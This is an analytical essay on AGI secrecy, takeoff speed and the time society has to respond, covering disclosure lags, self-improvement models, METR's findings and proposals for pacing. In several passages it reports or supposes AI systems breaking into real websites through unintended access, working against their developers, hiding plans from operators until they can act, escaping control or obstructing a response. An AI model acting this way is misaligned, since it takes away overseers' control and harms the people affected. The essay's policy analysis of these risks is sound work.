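AGI could greatly reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. Kokotajlo points out that Google needed many employees for Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and for Maven, a project to analyse military drone footage. Both became public after staff objected. If AI did most of the research, a company might need only a few dozen people who knew how capable its latest system was. It could monitor everything its AI workers wrote and erase their memory of a project when it ended, which it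 could not do with human staff. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the public by telling most of its workers very little, and AI would make this kind of secrecy easier.

Secrecy has limits. A company that suddenly dismissed most of its researchers would attract attention, and those who remained would still have friends at other companies. Kokotajlo also concedes that secrecy might fail if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. The company would then have to release a version of it to finish building it.

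A developer also can't tell outsiders what it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. The company found out only when it reviewed old records after the incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic also admits that its assessment of Model 2 is less certain than earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. People who saw only the first result could reach a very different conclusion about how far ahead Model 2 was than people who saw only the second.

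Kwon and Casper note that internal models can also change gradually. A company that sells a model has to decide when a version is finished and what to tell customers about it. If only its own staff use the model, the company can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems, with no launch to prompt an announcement.

Disagreement over what AGI means also makes it harder for outsiders to know whether a company has it. AGI may arrive without any event comparable to the New Mexico test, which left no doubt that the atomic bomb worked. A company whose system met OpenAI's definition could honestly deny having AGI under Kokotajlo's stricter one, which requires a system to match the best people at every cognitive task. Its rivals might call the same system AGI, and outsiders without access to it could not settle the dispute.

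## Whether a fast takeoff would outrun any response

Six months of secrecy would matter a great deal if a fast takeoff brought the effects of AGI within a year, but little if they took decades to arrive.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, which leaves time for elections, treaties and new institutions. A moderate one takes months or years, so people could react but would have little time to try different approaches. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, and people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. The usual definition of "fast" has since loosened to months or less, which includes the quicker part of Bostrom's moderate range.

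### The time left for a response

In the earlier notation, outsiders learn of AGI at time *D*, its effects become irreversible at time *E*, and the adjustment period is *E* − *D*. If institutions need a time *R* to understand the problem, agree on a response and carry it out, they have enough time only if:

*E* − *D* > *R*

Suppose the disclosure lag is 6 months, which is within the range of the few known cases, and institutions need 18 months.

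| Effects become irreversible after | Adjustment period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | Over 3 months before outsiders know |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months too short |
| 5 years | 54 months | Enough, with 36 months to spare |

With these numbers, a takeoff would outrun the response if it took less than 24 months. All the takeoffs Bostrom calls fast are shorter than that and all the slow ones are longer, so the dispute is about moderate takeoffs.

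Ending the secrecy wouldn't be enough in the 12-month case, because outsiders who learned of AGI on its first day would have only 12 months for a response that takes 18. To finish in time, they would have to start at least 6 months before AGI existed, or at least 15 months before in the 3-month case. So whether earlier, weaker systems would prompt them to start matters as much as how soon they hear about AGI.

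### AI that improves AI software

People who expect a takeoff within months or a few years usually argue that AI could do AI research. Better AI would do the research faster, which would produce still better AI. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where most of the improvement comes from the AI's own work. The loop could run on improvements in software alone (algorithms, training methods and data), without waiting for new chip factories.

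In a simple model, the speed of a takeoff depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality is roughly how much useful work the same chips can do, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far.

1. For quality to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). That is a factor of 2 if *r* is 1, about 1.4 if *r* is 2, and about 2.7 if *r* is 0.7.
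2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. AI does the research, so effort per month is proportional to software quality. After each doubling, it is twice as high.
4. Dividing the effort needed by the effort per month, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the last, which is the same as 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

Each doubling is quicker than the last if *r* is above 1, and slower if *r* is below 1, because good ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 6 months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

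| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

Even at *r* = 2, the ten doublings take 20 months, and the first five take 17 of those. The starting speed matters as much as the acceleration. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, all ten would take just over three months at *r* = 2 and four and a half years at *r* = 0.7.

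Nobody knows how many doublings would come before the effects became irreversible. At *r* = 1.2, five doublings take 24 months, the dividing line in the earlier example. Ten take 38 months, which would leave 14 months to spare.

### Estimates of *r*, and limits the model leaves out

Researchers estimate *r* from past software by comparing how much it improved with how much research went into it. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, so the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, for AI that has taken over AI research.

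That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the simple model gives 15 months for ten doublings at *r* = 3.6 and about 9,000 years at *r* = 0.4. The historical data are also hard to interpret, because researchers got much more computing power over the same years, which caused some of the progress.

The simple model also has no upper limit. When *r* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 20.5 months at *r* = 2. This is impossible because a chip performs a limited number of operations per second and any task requires some minimum number, so there is a best possible program for a given set of chips. Experiment time is another limit. At *r* = 2 the tenth doubling lasts 8 days, while developers currently spend weeks or months on a large training run. Unless AI found ways to learn from much shorter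 runs, progress would stop accelerating well before then.

Davidson and Houlden's own model includes a ceiling on software quality and assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles their output. It also includes a jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson's summary of the paper gives a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes gains from better chips. Davidson and Houlden describe these figures as guesses, which reflects the uncertainty about *r*. Even with its built-in limits, the model can produce a takeoff too fast for an 18-month response.

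### Why slow adoption might not help

The software loop needs only one developer and its data centres. Even if Patel is wrong and AGI would spread slowly among ordinary companies, most of their obstacles don't apply to an AI company doing its own research. It already has the computers, its staff know the technology better than anyone, and they don't need a licence to change their training code. They can often test a change by running it. The average lags of 40 to 50 years are for whole countries taking up a technology, so they are very weak evidence of how quickly an AI company could use AGI in its own research.

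People could in principle still switch off better software in a data centre, though, so it isn't yet an irreversible effect. An irreversible effect might be an AI copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or a company or government using AI to gain power that nobody else could challenge. Some irreversible effects require only an internet connection. Others require laboratories, factories or the cooperation of many people, so they would face the same delays as ordinary technologies.

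Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, doesn't find this very reassuring. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In November 2026 he estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

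### Would the economy give a warning?

If AI transformed the economy before it became dangerous, people would get a warning that was hard to miss. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano debated whether the economic transformation would come first. Yudkowsky began by commenting line by line on *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano had published in 2018.

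Christiano predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. To double in four, it would have to grow by 19% a year, faster than any large economy has grown for long. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff only in comparison with the alternative, in which output doubles within one year without first having doubled over four.

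He assumes that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would be almost as useful, so it would affect growth almost as much. By the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrived, the world would already be changing dramatically and people would be alarmed.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be slightly worse systems but denies that they will have almost as much effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, used mostly known techniques and still jumped far above the previous trend. Yudkowsky also points out that no cryptocurrency had all but one of Nakamoto's ideas a year before Bitcoin and did a tenth as many transactions. Chaum's electronic cash had, however, anticipated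 part of the design.

A small improvement can also change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would do better to keep quiet until it could hide all of them and act. Economic data might show no sign of this change until it was too late, because regulation would keep the earlier systems from having much effect. Yudkowsky's example is vaccine design, which already takes about a day. An AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time overall, since the rest of the delay comes after the design. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends the world.

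Christiano had anticipated the point about chimpanzees. He argues that evolution didn't select apes for the ability to build power stations, so a sudden jump in that ability is no surprise. Companies, however, are trying to make AI useful, and quantities that people work on directly tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that this is a reason AI might differ from evolution, but doesn't show that it will. He argues that evolution produced a modest change in design that worked across a huge range of tasks, so such changes exist and developers could find one too.

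AI has since improved through a long series of useful products, as Christiano expected. But by late 2026 an unreleased model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while most executives still saw no effect on their firms' productivity. Economic output has so far been a poor indicator of what AI can do, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano's estimate from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. If AI able to overthrow a government existed by late 2027, it would have arrived long before world output could complete a four-year doubling. His 2018 prediction might still come true, because it concerns when output grows rather than when the capability exists, but the growth would come too late to warn anyone.

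### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed fictional account of a fast takeoff. An imaginary company, OpenBrain, has AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, outperforms the best AI researchers by August, and is superintelligent by December. The public gets a smaller version of the programming model in July. In October a whistleblower reveals that a more advanced model appears to be working against the company's intentions, and the government has only weeks to decide whether to slow the project down. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

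In the scenario, takeoff lasts nine months from the arrival of the AI programmers to superintelligence. The public learns about the programmers after four months, and about their dangerous successor two months before superintelligence. An institution that needed 18 months to respond would be too late, and in the better ending a small committee acts instead.

A scenario's dates let people compare it with events, though they aren't evidence that anything will happen on schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the scenario, made this comparison in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They estimated that AI was making AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that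 large by November.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

### Has the loop started?

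The group's figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

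METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The ends of METR's range give factors of 1.2 and 2.4, so the five-month lead over the scenario is much less certain than it sounds.

Outsiders also can't check the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion took about a month to become public, and the redacted evidence behind it still isn't public.

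OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better models.

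These shares help to explain why AI can do a lot of research without speeding it up enormously. Suppose a project consists of equal tasks that have to happen one after another, and AI does some of them instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does a share *s*, the project goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

Automating 46% of research speeds it up by a factor of 1.9. At 90% the factor is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Going from 90% to 99% adds far more speed than going from nothing to 90%, so a company could automate most of its research before seeing the largest acceleration. Real projects would speed up less, since agents take time and people have to check their work, but the calculation shows how steady progress in automation could produce a sudden change in pace.

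OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are as productive as ten without, a 1.7-fold gain. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold acceleration for Anthropic, but that is a larger gain because it refers to the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

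Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this kind of evidence is too weak to justify confidence in a takeoff driven by software alone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, how likely such a takeoff was. Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040.

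Erdil's forecast has moved a long way in a year and a half. In April 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about three decades off, though the two dates may refer to slightly different things. Even Erdil's lower probability, about one in six, is alarming, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a plan it doesn't yet have.

### Not enough computers for the experiments

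A thousand AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to share the same chips. In the simple model, research effort doubles whenever software quality does. If research instead depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and the computing power stays fixed, doubling software quality raises effort by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

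Changing one assumption, setting *r* to 1.2, would make ten doublings take more than 17 years instead of 38 months. That would give almost any institution time to respond.

The change probably overstates how much a shortage of computing power would slow research. Better software would increase the effective supply by letting the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully. METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence against a severe shortage, but a company could easily have enough chips to go twice as fast and too few to go twenty times as fast. A shortage of computing power still seems to be the best reason to doubt the shortest takeoffs, and the companies' own data can't settle the question until they have automated much more of their research.

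### Judgment and feedback from the world

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. If AI research depends on judgments that nobody can check quickly, such as which direction to explore next, AI might automate the easy parts and then stall.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's chart of the longest tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the trend held, task length would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month response, and rules written for the models at the start would apply to very different ones at the end.

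The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. This weakness matters because designing good tests is a central part of AI research. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research is easier to check than it seems. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements on such measures tend to carry over to other work. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

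Patel also takes up an objection from a reader, Cindy Wu, who wrote that the hard part is choosing a measure that AI can't game and finding the data to train on. He answers the point about data with a study he helped fund, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that the data accounted for more of the progress in the first stage of training. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, which AI researchers could do without experts in every other field.

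That reply seems right about data but less convincing about measures. Someone still has to notice when a model does well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to show, and the models failed at something close to this when METR asked them for new tests. But people could keep doing that part. A few steps in the loop would then move only as fast as human judgment, which would slow the loop down but not necessarily stretch it to decades.

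The need for feedback is a bigger obstacle outside AI research, in slow work such as drug trials. This limits how fast AI could cure diseases or rebuild industries, but some irreversible effects don't depend on slow experiments.

### Early systems as a warning

Weaker AI systems have provided some of the early warning that people hoped for. By late 2026, METR and the developers themselves had told the public about AI that broke into other companies' computers and AI that sped up its own development. A response begun now would start before AGI arrives.

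A warning helps only if people act on it quickly enough. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. With yearly reports, a change at a random time would go unreported for six months on average, as long as the whole disclosure lag in the earlier example. Sarma and colleagues also call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that society would face several large problems at once, far faster than its institutions were designed to handle, with no room for slow trial and error.

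Yudkowsky doubts that warnings would lead to the right response at all. He argues that politicians react to alarm in their own ways, though specialists imagine governments will do what the specialists would do. His example in 2021 was COVID-19. The world was alarmed, but rich countries that had enough vaccine for themselves weren't rushing to build more factories, and the American drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace.

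### How quickly governments acted in 2020

COVID-19 is also the best recent test of how quickly governments respond to a threat that grows exponentially. Health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019.

| Response | Date in 2020 | Days after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| China locks down Wuhan | 23 January | 23 |
| World Health Organization declares an international emergency | 30 January | 30 |
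| Italy announces a national lockdown | 9 March | 69 |
| Britain announces a national lockdown | 23 March | 83 |
| The United States enacts a $2.2 trillion relief package | 27 March | 87 |
| Britain authorises the first fully tested vaccine | 2 December | 337 |

Western governments took ten to twelve weeks to adopt emergency measures that almost nobody had thought politically possible in January. The vaccine took eleven months, a record. Moderna had designed its vaccine by 13 January, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. This supports Yudkowsky's point that design was no longer the obstacle, though much of the remaining time went on trials, which were needed to find out whether the vaccines worked.

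Ordinary legislation takes even longer. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. So 18 months is too long an estimate for an emergency order and too short for a major new law. If an emergency order were enough and took three months, there would be time for it in the 12-month takeoff from the earlier example, but the 3-month takeoff would still be over before anyone outside knew about it.

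Preparation made a large difference. Taiwan had rebuilt its epidemic control system after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease. On 31 December 2019, the day of the first report, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers.

Delay was harmful because the epidemic grew so quickly. In early March 2020 infections in much of Europe were doubling about every three days, so waiting another week meant roughly five times as many. It is therefore useful to measure a response by how many doublings it takes. Britain's 83 days would be less than half of a six-month software doubling at the start of takeoff, but would span ten doublings at the eight-day length of the last one at *r* = 2.

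Governments responding to Covid in 2020 had several advantages they would lack in a fast takeoff. Quarantine is centuries old, so officials knew what they could do, whereas nobody has an established method for dealing with an AI that has escaped control. Hospitals filled up in public view, while a takeoff could happen inside a company that reported little. British ministers could watch Italy's epidemic, which was about two weeks ahead of their own, but there might be only one takeoff and no earlier country to learn from. Governments that locked down late still saved many lives, but a late response to AI might come after its effects had become irreversible. A capable AI, unlike a virus, might also try to prevent the response, as might a company or government that expected to gain from the takeoff.

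Other differences would make AI easier to deal with. Lockdowns required billions of people to stay at home, while an order to stop training the most advanced models would apply to a handful of companies and their data centres. Governments had less than three months between the first report from Wuhan and the spring lockdowns, whereas they have had years of public argument about advanced AI. But the lockdowns came only once hospitals were overwhelmed or about to be, and a government that waited for equally visible harm from AI would lose most of that head start.

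## Ways to gain time for adjustment

When an AI company develops a dangerous capability, criminals and terrorists usually can't get it at once, so everyone else has some time to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks governments should make the most of the buffer instead of trying to keep dangerous AI away from people permanently.

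### Adaptation buffers

The best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-3 in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

A government can therefore monitor the few companies with the most advanced models. But if it wants to stop terrorists from ever getting a fixed capability, such as help with engineering smallpox, it has to monitor more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would be a suspect, because soil contains traces of uranium.

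During the buffer, officials know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests they could teach power grid operators about the coming attacks, get the abilities of the newest models into common security software, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some of these defences don't involve AI.

A capability usually reaches everyone through an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it. Users of a closed model have to send their requests to the developer, who can refuse them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights irreversible and describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time.

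On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had first reached its score on a general scale of capability 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to be wider in hacking ability. Barry estimates it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's earlier estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

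Suppose a company announces on 1 January that its new closed model can break into the software hospitals use. The company gives the software's makers access to the model, and they take two months to find and repair the flaws. Hospitals then need four months to install the repairs, so they finish by 1 July. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, attackers get the same ability in July, after the repairs are installed. If the gap is only 93 days, attackers get it on 4 April, when hospitals are about one month into the installation.

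The real buffer could be shorter for two reasons. If the company had kept its model secret for two months while open-weight developers continued at their own pace, the hospitals would have had two months less. Repairs can also help attackers by revealing where the flaws were. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had been published but hadn't yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

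Toner suggests two ways to gain time for adjustment. Companies can delay wide access, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities so that people start preparing before anyone has them. She thinks tests of models that could help novices make known pathogens had already given enough warning to start preparing.

Toner's argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer wouldn't help much if the danger came from the leading company's own model, which could do harm before any other developer caught up. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

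### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work out which defences to build. They define societal adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. People can do this before an attack, during it or after it has succeeded.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to trick particular people into giving away access to a company's systems. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details (avoidance). It can make the emails less likely to work by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and letting only a few people open sensitive files (defence). If the criminal still gets in and sells the files to a foreign government, the files will be less useful if the company has planted false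 documents among them (remedy).

Modest measures to reduce the number of attacks, their success rate and the cost of each success can add up. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $10 million. Halving all three would cut the total to $1.25 million.

Adaptation can delay when a capability's effects become irreversible (*E*), though it doesn't change when outsiders learn of the capability (*D*). For example, a country with spare equipment and a repair plan for its power grid might recover from an attack that would otherwise do lasting damage.

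### Releasing models gradually

A developer could release each slightly better model as soon as it was ready, which would shorten the disclosure lag and let the public see capabilities grow in small steps. If models double in quality every six months, releasing one every two months would show the public improvements of about 26% at a time, compared with a fourfold jump if the developer released one a year.

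Gradual release keeps each step small only while progress is slow. If AI sped up research until model quality doubled every month, models released two months apart would each be four times as good as the last. The public also learns nothing from gradual release about the models a company keeps for itself, which matter most in a fast takeoff. And people can ignore the models that are released, as most did with GPT-3.

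Frequent releases may also shrink the adaptation buffer, because rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers. A company can reduce this risk by opening each model to a few users first and more people later, which Bernardi and colleagues call staged release. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to software maintainers before the public. Staged release gives defenders a head start, but it gives the public less chance to see for itself what new models can do.

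### Disclosing progress early

Companies could report the capabilities of their internal models without releasing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is automated, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements would go beyond what laws already require companies to report about internal use.

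In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, data that AI companies rarely share, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token (a word or part of a word) a 50% chance would have a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

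The data showed outsiders a sudden acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If a response took 18 months, the loss would fall further in that time at the new rate than in ten years at the old rate. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so its models may not have improved as quickly at predicting other text.

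Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which has also fallen over time.

Early disclosure brings *D* forward, but it can't add more time than the secrecy would have lasted. It might add less, because rivals who learn how far ahead the leader is may speed up. Pachocki acknowledges that his figures help competitors but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. Companies can withhold the most useful details, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

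### Slowing development

Slowing development postpones *E*, so in principle it can gain as much time as people need. In the most prominent proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) calls for "pacing", which means improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers have better models to study.

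Pacing means slowing AI development without pausing it altogether. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares it to "flattening the curve" of an epidemic, but complains that nobody has settled how it would work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed laws including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

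These waits may gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a wait of about six months would gain one year, the least Amodei hopes for. A wait could still be useful if the company had to tell outsiders about the model when the wait began, because they would then know about the model before it started to speed up research.

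Rivals abroad are a bigger problem. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

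Raschka's figures put the best Chinese open-weight model only about three months behind the best closed models on sale, which supports Lifland's point about the lead. American companies may be further ahead with models they haven't released. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much.

### Choosing what to limit

Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects new transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

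One difficulty is that companies split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. A limit of 0.60 would stop the second company but not the first. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character.

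The other difficulty is harder to fix. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of pacing would have to make up for its weaknesses.

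### The bills in Congress

Legislators could make limits compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest and sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is in effect already the Trump administration's approach. A rule that covers only release could delay public access, but the company could still use the model for its own research.

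The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Officials could set limits on how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues give a timetable only for SAFE. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. On that forecast, only the emergency powers would be available in time, and officials would have to recognise an emergency before most of the new testing had begun.

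The White House can act faster than Congress, and its AI task force has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Restriction or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to damage than restrict what AI companies can release. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they keep this argument separate from their argument about the slow spread of AI. They accept that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

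They argue that restrictions fail all at once because they depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no equivalent. A cheaper way of training models could make a restricted capability available to anyone. Governments that wanted to keep control would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers could work. If they had neglected other defences, the damage would be worse when the restrictions failed.

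Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the early internet. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could knock out major shopping sites. Companies responded by building safer browsers, paying people to report flaws and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and defenders benefited from them because they knew their own systems best.

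But companies built many of those defences after the attacks began, which was tolerable because most of the damage could be repaired. Resilience takes time to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite the fall in collisions between cars and pedestrians in Britain as a successful adaptation, but it took decades. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

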